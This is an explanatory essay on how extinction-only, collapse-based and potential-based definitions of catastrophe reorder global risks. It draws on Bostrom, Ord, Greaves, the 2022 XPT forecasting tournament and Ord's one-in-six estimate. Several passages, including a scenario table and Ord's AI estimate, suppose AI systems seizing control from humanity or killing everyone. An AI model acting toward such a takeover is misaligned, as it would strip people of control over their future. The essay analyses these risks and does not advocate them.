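# How the definition of catastrophe changes which global risks come first

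## What does each definition count as a catastrophe?

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could seriously harm people all over the world. The usual examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, extreme climate change and the loss of human control over advanced AI. Researchers estimate how likely each one is and how bad it would be, and governments and charities can use these estimates to decide where to direct money and attention first.

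The ranking of global risks depends on what "catastrophe" means. A nuclear war might kill billions of people but leave survivors who rebuild within a few centuries. A world dictatorship might kill far fewer people but never end. Someone who ranks risks by deaths puts the war first, but may put the dictatorship first if they rank by how much of the future's value is lost.

Three definitions cover most of the literature. An extinction-only definition counts an event only if no humans survive it, though forecasters often set the threshold at fewer than 5,000 people alive. A collapse-based definition counts an event that kills a large share of humanity or ends industrial civilisation worldwide, even if people later recover. A potential-based definition counts an event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had, even if no one dies. Philosophers usually call this an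 existential catastrophe, and an existential risk is the risk of one.

### Lost potential in Bostrom and Ord

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in its present sense. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. Victims can recover from an endurable disaster or learn to cope with it, while a terminal one kills them or cripples them for good. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that it "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom called a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade extremely horrible but classed it as endurable, and so not existential, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

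Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the definition to cover "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and also the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". "Premature" means before technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly reach. Humanity can fail in four ways on this scheme:

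- It dies out before maturity (human extinction).
- It survives but never reaches maturity (permanent stagnation).
- It reaches maturity in a dismal form that nobody can put right (flawed realization).
- It reaches maturity in good shape and something ruins its prospects later (subsequent ruination).

By "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life and not *Homo sapiens*, so people could evolve or redesign themselves into another species without any catastrophe.

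In his 2002 paper, Bostrom does not count extinction as a disaster if it really would be better not to exist, but in his 2013 paper he counts every premature extinction, even a benign one. The later definition therefore combines a purely descriptive part, extinction, with a part that depends on what one thinks is valuable.

Permanence matters so much here because of an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He believed the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater, because the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and the surviving 1% could have descendants throughout that time. Bostrom calculates that a billion people living at a time for a billion years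 comes to ten thousand trillion lives of normal length. The argument depends on the survivors recovering and on future lives counting as much as present ones. Someone who rejects either premise has much less reason to treat extinction as a separate class of catastrophe.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the shortest definition in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020): an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He divides such catastrophes by what gets locked in, which may be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form.

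Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects several other passages from the book that show how far Ord's definition reaches. Ord leaves the threshold vague but requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A collapse still counts if there is a remote chance of recovery. Freezing the world in its current state would also count if our potential far exceeds what we have now, and Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate a child. A slow disaster dates from the point of no return, so climate change could cause an existential catastrophe this century even if its worst effects came much later.

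Convergence Analysis suggests changing Ord's definition to refer to the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, because "destruction" alone could be read as complete destruction. Under either wording, a smaller loss that leaves the future permanently worse than it might have been is a trajectory change rather than an existential catastrophe.

### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

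Work on global catastrophic risk mostly defines a catastrophe by the number of deaths, but the thresholds vary widely. According to a review by Baum (2009), the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, sets the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage. Both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic would qualify.

Later thresholds are far higher. The Global Priorities Project, a research group, set its threshold at the deaths of about 10% of the world's population or a comparable impact, according to Gizmodo. *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) also used 10%, which today means more than 800 million people. *Climate Endgame*, a paper on extreme climate change, sets the threshold at a loss of 25% of the population, or over two billion people, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as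 food, within years or decades.

A definition can also use economic loss as its measure. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on Bostrom's more recent work, quotes a threshold of a more than 50% drop in world GDP that lasts for over a decade.

The highest of these death thresholds is about two hundred times the lowest. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would be a global catastrophe under Bostrom and Ćirković's definition but would fall well short of the other death thresholds. It would also be too small for the collapse-based definition, whose threshold is a "large" share of humanity, which can reasonably be read as 10%. None of the death thresholds includes a condition about what happens afterwards.

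Some writers also make the opposite mistake, using "existential risk", the term for the potential-based definition, to mean only extinction. Gizmodo, for example, described existential risks as those severe enough to wipe out all humans. Convergence Analysis found the same habit among specialists, and sensibly recommends that people who mean extinction say "extinction".

### Three meanings of "collapse"

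Writers use "collapse" for a fall in population, for the breakdown of a society's infrastructure and institutions, and for a permanent breakdown. These do not always happen together. A quarter of humanity could die while ports, power stations and governments kept running. Industrial society could also fail with few deaths at first, if food and medicine lasted.

Academic definitions tend to focus on how well a society functions. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines societal collapse as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide essentials such as food, housing and security. *Climate Endgame* defines it as political fragmentation or state failure combined with a rapid and enduring loss of capital, and treats higher mortality as a possible result of collapse rather than part of the definition.

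*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates how long a collapse lasts from whether recovery is possible. A collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, and a failure to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery will never come. Two disasters with similar death tolls can therefore lead to very different futures if only one leaves knowledge and the means of reconstruction intact.

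Anyone who predicts an unrecoverable collapse, after which industrial society never returns, therefore has to show more than enormous damage. They also have to explain why the survivors' descendants could not rebuild in all the time available to them. Bostrom suggests that the disaster might destroy a resource that recovery depends on, or that the human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly. People might also discover a means of destruction so cheap that tiny groups could bring down civilisation, and be unable to forget it. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom worried that a second industrial revolution would have to start without the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, because the first had used them up.

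The most severe collapses are hard to distinguish from extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg write in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* that a catastrophe causes extinction only if it kills everybody or prevents a long-term recovery. A few thousand scattered survivors might die out generations later, and a forecasting threshold of 5,000 people counts a group of that size as already extinct.

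### Greaves on expected value

Neither Bostrom nor Ord defines "potential" precisely. Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, considers a series of more exact definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), starting with the extinction of the human species. Greaves finds two faults with this definition. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever happens, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only an early end can be a catastrophe. Second, the species boundary has no moral importance in itself, provided that our successors are as intelligent and as capable of feeling as we are.

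Greaves's improved version is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She adds "sentient" to Bostrom's phrase, which changes the classification of a world where unfeeling machines have replaced humans. Bostrom would say that intelligent life continues there in a badly flawed form. Greaves's wording makes the outcome an extinction, because sentient life has ended.

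Even this version leaves out cases that worry people who study existential risk. Survivors of a war might live at subsistence level forever, or climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any nearer. Greaves therefore considers defining an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future.

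That definition has an odd consequence when applied with hindsight. Suppose somebody helps a stranger across the road. The small delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of their descendants founds a permanent tyranny. Helping the stranger then counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves does not think this refutes the definition, since nobody could have foreseen the result or had a reason to act differently. But she thinks it more natural to judge an event by the prospects it leaves, which she measures by expected value.

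Expected value is a probability-weighted average, found by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 50% chance of a splendid future worth 1,000, a 40% chance of a mediocre one worth 100, and a 10% chance of early extinction, worth 0. The expected value is 500 + 40 + 0, or 540. Now suppose that an event cuts the chance of the splendid future to 10% and raises the chance of the mediocre one to 60% and of early extinction to 30%. The expected value falls to 160, a loss of about 70%.

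Greaves's test for an event C, slightly simplified, is:

E(now) − E(C) > α × (E(now) − E(X))

E(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) is its expected value if C happens, and X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. Losses are measured against painless extinction, so a 100% loss equals the value that would be lost if people simply stopped existing. A future full of misery can be worse than that, making the loss greater than 100%. The threshold α is the fraction that counts as a large loss. Greaves suggests 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable. The event in the example, with its 70% loss, is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold.

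The probabilities are those that the available evidence supports, but Greaves considers only what an event would cause and ignores what it would reveal about the past, a method called counterfactual imaging. For example, if a dictatorship secretly made itself impossible to overthrow and the public later found out, everyone's estimate of how good the future will be would drop sharply on the day of the discovery, even though the damage happened at the takeover. Without this method, the discovery would be classed as the catastrophe.

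She then returns to "potential" and considers three readings. The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. Hardly anything reduces potential in this sense, because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore everyone, and a dictatorship with a small chance of escape would leave potential unchanged. The second is how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course from now on. This reading excludes many of the disasters people fear most, which are disasters because humanity will not follow that course. The third weights the value of each possible future by its probability, which makes potential the same as expected value.

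The argument is convincing as far as classification goes, but the two definitions still differ in one case. Convergence Analysis distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. Greaves's definition is broader because it is based on expected value, and an event that makes humanity very likely to squander its potential can reduce expected value as much as one that makes good futures impossible.

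Under the definition Greaves settles on, an event must wipe out a large share of humanity's expected value, and the loss must be permanent. She includes "permanent" to exclude a contrived case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people and history then carries on as before. The whole approach also assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves acknowledges that some philosophers deny this because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, doubt that people never being born is a loss, or think other animals would be better off without us. These philosophers would need a benchmark other than painless extinction.

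### Eight scenarios under three definitions

The table applies the three definitions to eight imagined outcomes. In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human aims gain decisive control of the world. Value erosion is a gradual loss of what makes the future worth having, with no single disaster.

| Scenario | Extinction-only | Collapse-based | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plague kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
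| Nuclear winter, and civilisation recovers | No | Yes | No |
| Nuclear winter, and civilisation never recovers | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI takeover spares humans | No | No, if few die and industry keeps running | Yes, if the loss of control is permanent and the future under AI holds little of value |
| AI kills everyone and builds a flourishing civilisation | Yes | Yes | No, if the new civilisation is about as valuable as ours could have been |
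| Permanent dictatorship | No | No, unless it kills on a huge scale | Yes, if most of the future's value is lost under it |
| Permanent stagnation | No | No | Yes, if most of the future's value lay beyond the present level |
| Slow value erosion | No | No | Yes, if it never reverses |

The table shows that the definitions do not fit inside one another, with extinction as the narrowest and lost potential as the widest. A nuclear winter followed by recovery could kill billions of people, but only the collapse-based definition counts it. The last three rows count only under the potential-based definition. If AI kills everyone and goes on to flourish, the event is a catastrophe by any measure based on human deaths, but it may leave the value of the future intact.

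This last case arises in Sienicki and Sienicki's own classification. They treat the end of *Homo sapiens* as existential because they assume humanity's prospects would end with it, and they accept that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to reclassify it. Whether such successors could be valuable enough is a separate question.

Almost every event that meets an extinction-only definition also meets a collapse-based one, since an event that kills everyone kills a large share of humanity. The exception is if people stopped having children while machines kept industry going. Humans would then die out without a mass killing or any interruption to industrial civilisation.

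The potential-based definition has the most conditions, which is a practical weakness. Two people who agree on every fact about a dictatorship can disagree about whether life under it has lost most of its value, whereas counting survivors would settle whether a catastrophe had occurred under the extinction-only definition. Bostrom accepts that the potential-based definition is partly evaluative. In his scheme, extinction and stagnation have descriptive criteria, but a flawed realization requires a value judgement.

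The choice of α matters mostly in the lower rows. A plague that kills everyone counts as a catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%, but a dictatorship under which life is drab but bearable might count only at 50%. Whether stagnation counts depends on what one thinks humanity would otherwise have achieved. Bostrom gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of human life for a civilisation that spreads through the reachable universe, and a billion comfortable years on Earth is almost nothing in comparison. Someone who expects humanity to stay on Earth anyway could reasonably conclude that stagnation loses much less than half.

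In the first years after a nuclear war, nobody would know which of the two nuclear winters they were living through. Suppose the evidence then gave civilisation a 40% chance of never recovering, and suppose that a collapse without recovery would destroy nearly all of the future's value. The war would have reduced expected value by roughly 40%, which is below both of Greaves's thresholds. The war itself would therefore not be an existential catastrophe, although a collapse without recovery would be. Estimating the existential risk from nuclear war therefore requires multiplying the probability of war by the probability that civilisation never recovers from it, and the second probability is much harder to find evidence for.

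## Do the same forecasters rank hazards differently for mass death and for extinction?

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with strong forecasting records thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The same people thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

These two rankings are compatible, because a hazard's extinction risk is the product of two probabilities:

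P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given the catastrophe)

The second factor is the hazard's conditional extinction probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hazard A has a 10% chance of causing mass death and that 1% of such disasters would end in extinction. Its extinction risk is 0.1%. Hazard B has only a 2% chance of causing mass death, but 20% of its disasters would end in extinction, so its extinction risk is 0.4%. B ranks below A for mass death but above it for extinction, because B's conditional probability is twenty times A's, while A is only five times as likely to cause mass death.

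The formula assumes that every extinction is also a mass-death catastrophe, which is nearly always true.

### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses those numbers, but her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the first count must be right. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, as well as people who study existential risk in general.

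The organisers asked how likely each main hazard was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and how likely it was to cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The first question roughly matches the collapse-based definition and the second matches the extinction-only definition. Neither matches the potential-based definition.

Ezra Karger, one of the institute's research directors, describes the four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers combined the superforecaster teams with the expert teams. In the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants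 gave written reasons for their forecasts throughout.

Forecasting tournaments usually reward people whose predictions come true, which is impractical for a question about 2100. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a personal forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. A participant who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% could still score well by correctly predicting that superforecasters would put it far lower.

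There is some evidence that people who score well this way also make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds over many decades. People can also score well by knowing a group's opinions, even if the group is wrong. According to Hadshar, superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

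### The superforecasters' two rankings

The table shows the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100, as Hadshar reports them. The last column divides the extinction forecast by the mass-death forecast.

| Hazard | More than 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Implied conditional extinction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
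| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

Nuclear weapons lead the mass-death list by a factor of 1.9. But the forecasts imply that an AI catastrophe is almost ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction, which puts AI well ahead on the extinction list. Many forecasters doubted that even a large nuclear war would kill people in the remotest places.

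The order also reverses lower in the ranking, among natural hazards. The superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing mass death, twenty times their figure for other natural causes, such as a large asteroid. But they gave natural pathogens only a 0.0018% chance of causing extinction, less than half their figure for other natural causes.

Whether nuclear weapons and AI switch places between the two lists also depends on the date. For 2030, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead on both, with 0.5% against 0.01% for mass death and 0.001% against 0.0001% for extinction. For 2050, they put AI ahead on extinction, at 0.03% against 0.01%, but still behind on mass death, at 0.73% against 1.83%. Anyone quoting a ranking from the tournament therefore needs to give the date as well as the definition.

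The implied conditional probabilities are only rough, because a ratio of medians can differ from the median of individual ratios. Suppose three people put the chance of mass death at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.1% and 0.2%. The medians are 2% and 0.2%, which imply a conditional probability of 10%. But the individual conditional probabilities are 90%, 5% and 2%, with a median of 5%. Medians for separate hazards also need not add up to the median for the total. The extinction forecasts for the separate hazards sum to less than half of the 1% that superforecasters gave for extinction from any cause, which was a separate question.

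The pathogen figures are less reliable than the others. The institute's funders worried that discussing biological threats could spread dangerous information, so the institute left these questions out of the main tournament and asked them in a one-off survey afterwards. Participants did not discuss them in teams, and the combined row is just the sum of the medians for engineered and natural pathogens. For mass death, pathogens and AI are too close to tell which ranks second.

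The extinction forecasts also seem less stable than the mass-death forecasts. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave a median of 1.82% for mass death from AI, only a little below the full group's. Their median for extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the full group's and barely above the full group's median for nuclear extinction. The change in ranking may well still hold among the best scorers, since they gave lower estimates for every hazard.

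Karger acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader pointed out that people in a parallel survey of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed considered views. But even a much smaller effect could change the ranking of hazards whose extinction forecasts differ by a factor of five.

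### The experts saw AI as the greater danger on both measures

The AI experts' median estimates for AI were 12% for mass death and 3% for extinction by 2100. The nuclear experts' estimates for nuclear weapons were 8% and 0.55%. Ranking each hazard by its own specialists' estimates therefore puts AI first for both outcomes. However, this compares different people for each hazard, and the groups were small (about 30 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts). People who specialise in a danger may also be unusually worried about it.

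The two-factor formula helps to locate the disagreement between experts and superforecasters:

- **AI:** the experts' mass-death forecast was 5.6 times the superforecasters', but the implied conditional extinction probabilities were fairly close, at 25% and 18%. The groups disagreed mainly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen at all.
- **Nuclear weapons:** the experts' mass-death forecast was only twice the superforecasters', while their implied conditional probability was almost four times as high, at 6.9% against 1.9%. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict.

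More research on how crops and people would cope with a nuclear winter could therefore narrow the disagreement about nuclear risk, but it would do little to narrow the disagreement about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, especially on long-range questions, where they had little reason to fear being proved wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

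The experts who took part were not a representative sample. About 42% of them, versus 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about extinction from AI. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts' medians partly reflect who stayed.

### A similar flip in 2008

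The same reversal appeared before the tournament, in a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They asked experts how likely each hazard was to cause various death tolls by 2100. The respondents gave nuclear wars a 30% chance of killing at least a million people, a 10% chance of killing a billion and a 1% chance of causing extinction. Hadshar gives the survey's figures for superintelligent AI as 5% for a billion deaths and 5% for extinction.

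In the 2008 estimates, nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, then about 15% of humanity, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Both ratios are close to the superforecasters' ratios in 2022, although the 2008 probabilities are much higher. The figures for AI imply that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would almost certainly kill everyone.

Raising the death toll can also widen the gap between two hazards without changing their order. The 2008 respondents gave nuclear terrorism a 15% chance of killing a million people, half their figure for nuclear war. They gave it a 1% chance of killing a billion, a tenth of their figure for war, and a 0.03% chance of causing extinction, about a thirtieth. Terrorists might destroy a city, but they are very unlikely to obtain the hundreds of weapons that a global catastrophe would require.

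### What the forecasters got wrong about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
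| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world had achieved by 2024.

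These mistakes matter for the ranking because AI would overtake nuclear weapons and lead both lists if the superforecasters' figure for mass death from AI nearly doubled. A survey after the tournament suggests how much they might raise their estimates if they expected faster progress. Those who answered gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. The median rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative. The survey did not repeat the mass-death question, but a proportional increase even half as large there would put AI ahead of nuclear weapons.

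The case for adopting the experts' numbers is weaker. Across all the resolved questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and how worried they were about long-range risk. Superforecasters already expected powerful AI this century. In the interview, Karger gives their date for an advanced AI system as 2060, and the experts' as 2046. The superforecasters doubted that such systems would cause a disaster by 2100, and benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of whether they will.

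Part of the disagreement is about when AI would become dangerous. In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Karger says the gap almost closed in forecasts for the next thousand years, with the worried group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Those forecasts covered a wider set of outcomes, which also included the death of half of humanity together with a large fall in wellbeing.

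### Newer forecasts

The tournament's forecasts date from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a more recent estimate from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. As of March 2026, Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, five times the superforecasters' total. That estimate covers all causes together, so it cannot show whether the order of the hazards has changed.

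The wording "near-extinction" also affects the comparison. An earlier pair of Metaculus questions, which Hadshar cites, did cover AI separately. Forecasters gave a 3.99% chance that an AI failure would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 and a 1.9% chance that it would kill more than 95%. The second figure is almost half the first, compared with 18% for the superforecasters' AI medians. But killing 95% of today's population would leave about 400 million survivors, while the tournament's extinction question required fewer than 5,000.

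## What happens to the one-in-six estimate when the definition changes?

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. Journalists and politicians have often repeated the number as the chance of human extinction. Existential catastrophe is a broader category, so the estimate falls if it covers only extinction. How far it falls depends mostly on AI, which accounts for more than half of the total.

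### Ord's table, risk by risk

Ord estimated the chance that each source of risk causes an existential catastrophe by about 2120. Aird (2020) copied these estimates into a public database of similar estimates.

| Source | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
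| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

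The top four rows make up almost the whole total. Everything from nuclear war downwards adds about a third of a percentage point.

The rows add up to about 19%, slightly more than one in six, partly because simple addition counts a century with two catastrophes twice. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17.8%. Ord's figures are also round numbers, which may explain the remaining difference.

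On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020, *#72*) asked Ord how seriously people should take the one-in-six total. He described it as his best guess at the chance that "humanity fails to make it through this century with our potential intact". That includes both extinction and an irrevocable collapse of civilisation "or something similar".

The one-in-six estimate also allows for humanity's response. Ord expects near misses with AI and engineered pathogens to frighten people into acting, which would roughly halve the danger. If the world mostly kept ignoring these risks, his estimate would double to about one in three, even with the same definition of catastrophe. He suggested that one in three might be the better headline figure, because it shows how much risk a serious effort could remove.

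Ord gets his 10% figure for AI by multiplying two estimates. He gives a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. Neither is an estimate of deaths, so the calculation doesn't show how likely such a catastrophe would be to kill everyone.

It is also unclear which AI disasters the 10% covers. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird points out that Ord focuses on systems that seize control in pursuit of their own goals, but also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future run by AI. Ord does not say whether the estimate includes these last two. This affects how much of the 10% is extinction risk, because someone who misuses AI to take power will presumably want people to rule.

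Four years later, in a talk published as *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord went back over the four best-known risks. He judged that:

- Climate risk had fallen. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered, and extreme warming from a given amount of carbon looked less likely than before.
- Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire, and a donor that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.
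- The picture for pandemics was mixed. Covid exposed weak institutions, but scientists developed vaccines within a year.
- The picture for AI was mixed too. Companies were racing one another, while governments had begun to take the danger seriously.

Ord gave no new probabilities, because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none had moved that far. One of his reasons for comfort about AI has since weakened. He noted that language models are not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals by acting in the world), but companies now routinely build agents out of them.

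### How "existential" turned into "extinction"

Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe is often mistaken for an estimate of human extinction. The Phys.org article *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) makes this mistake in its headline, though its text correctly attributes an estimate of "existential catastrophe" to Ord. The journalist Tom Chivers, reviewing the book for The Spectator, gave one in six as the chance that we will not survive. Even Wiblin, a specialist who has worked on these questions for years, introduced Ord's table during the interview as a list of chances of human extinction.

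Ord's own short explanations probably encourage this. The University of Oxford's *We're all playing Russian roulette* quotes him as saying that an existential risk means either everyone dies or civilisation collapses and never recovers. This leaves out the permanent dystopias his book includes. His favourite comparison, Russian roulette, also suggests death rather than a bad future.

### Working out an extinction-only figure

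Let *s* be the share of Ord's AI catastrophes that end in human extinction. If the other risks stay as they are, at 6.7 percentage points, the total becomes:

Extinction risk = 6.7% + 10% × *s*

This comes to 7.7% if *s* is 10%, 11.7% if it is 50%, and 15.7% if it is 90%, or from about 1 in 13 to a little less than 1 in 6.

These results are still too high, because they treat every catastrophe from another source as an extinction. Ord's "other risks from human activity" include dystopias, which people survive by definition, alongside dangers such as nanotechnology and microbes brought back from other planets. A pandemic could also leave survivors who never rebuild. Let *r* be the share of the non-AI catastrophes that end in extinction, so that the total is 6.7% × *r* + 10% × *s*:

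| | *s* = 10% | *s* = 50% | *s* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 100% | 7.7% | 11.7% | 15.7% |
| *r* = 50% | 4.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| *r* = 10% | 1.7% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

The lowest figure is about a tenth of Ord's total, and reaching it doesn't require changing any judgment about how dangerous a technology is.

The order of the risks can change as well. If all the engineered pandemics in Ord's estimate would kill everyone, AI ranks first only when *s* is above one third, because a third of AI's 10% risk equals the 3.3% risk from pandemics. If half of those pandemics would kill everyone, the threshold falls to one sixth.

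Nuclear war shows how different the discounts can be. Ord says there is no known scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to extinction. In the online discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*, one reader put the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 1 in 1.8 billion, or roughly 1 in 18 million over a century. Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a century is 1 in 1,000. The reader's estimate may well be too confident, and another commenter objected that so few data points cannot rule out a badly mistaken model. But even cutting the risk of nuclear extinction to zero would lower Ord's total by only 0.1 percentage points. The discounts for engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories affect the total much more.

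A collapse-based definition has the opposite effect on nuclear war, raising its estimate. According to Aird, Ord reached his 0.1% by multiplying a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. If every full-scale war counted, whether or not people later recovered, the figure would be 5%, fifty times higher. Nuclear war would then rank above AI if fewer than half of the AI catastrophes in Ord's estimate killed a large share of humanity or ended industrial civilisation. This comparison ignores AI disasters from which people recover, which Ord's figure excludes. Another reader of the 2024 talk reached a similar ranking by intuition. They accepted Ord's view of extinction but ranked nuclear war far above every other risk for a return to the Middle Ages with no clear way back.

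### What 22 forecasters agreed and disagreed about

Ord's table gives one person's estimates. For the follow-up to its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagree strongly about AI two quite different questions about it.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 worried about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The worried group were specialists recommended by the study's funder and people in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read, argued and looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

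Rosenberg and colleagues defined "existential catastrophe" more narrowly than Bostrom or Ord do. They counted only human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse that began before 2100. A collapse counted only if, for at least a million years, world GDP stayed below $1 trillion (about 1% of its 2022 level) or the population stayed below one million. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and comfortable would not count, nor would a prosperous dictatorship that lasted forever.

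The participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one of three bad outcomes over the next thousand years: human extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in average human wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. The last two did not have to be permanent. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

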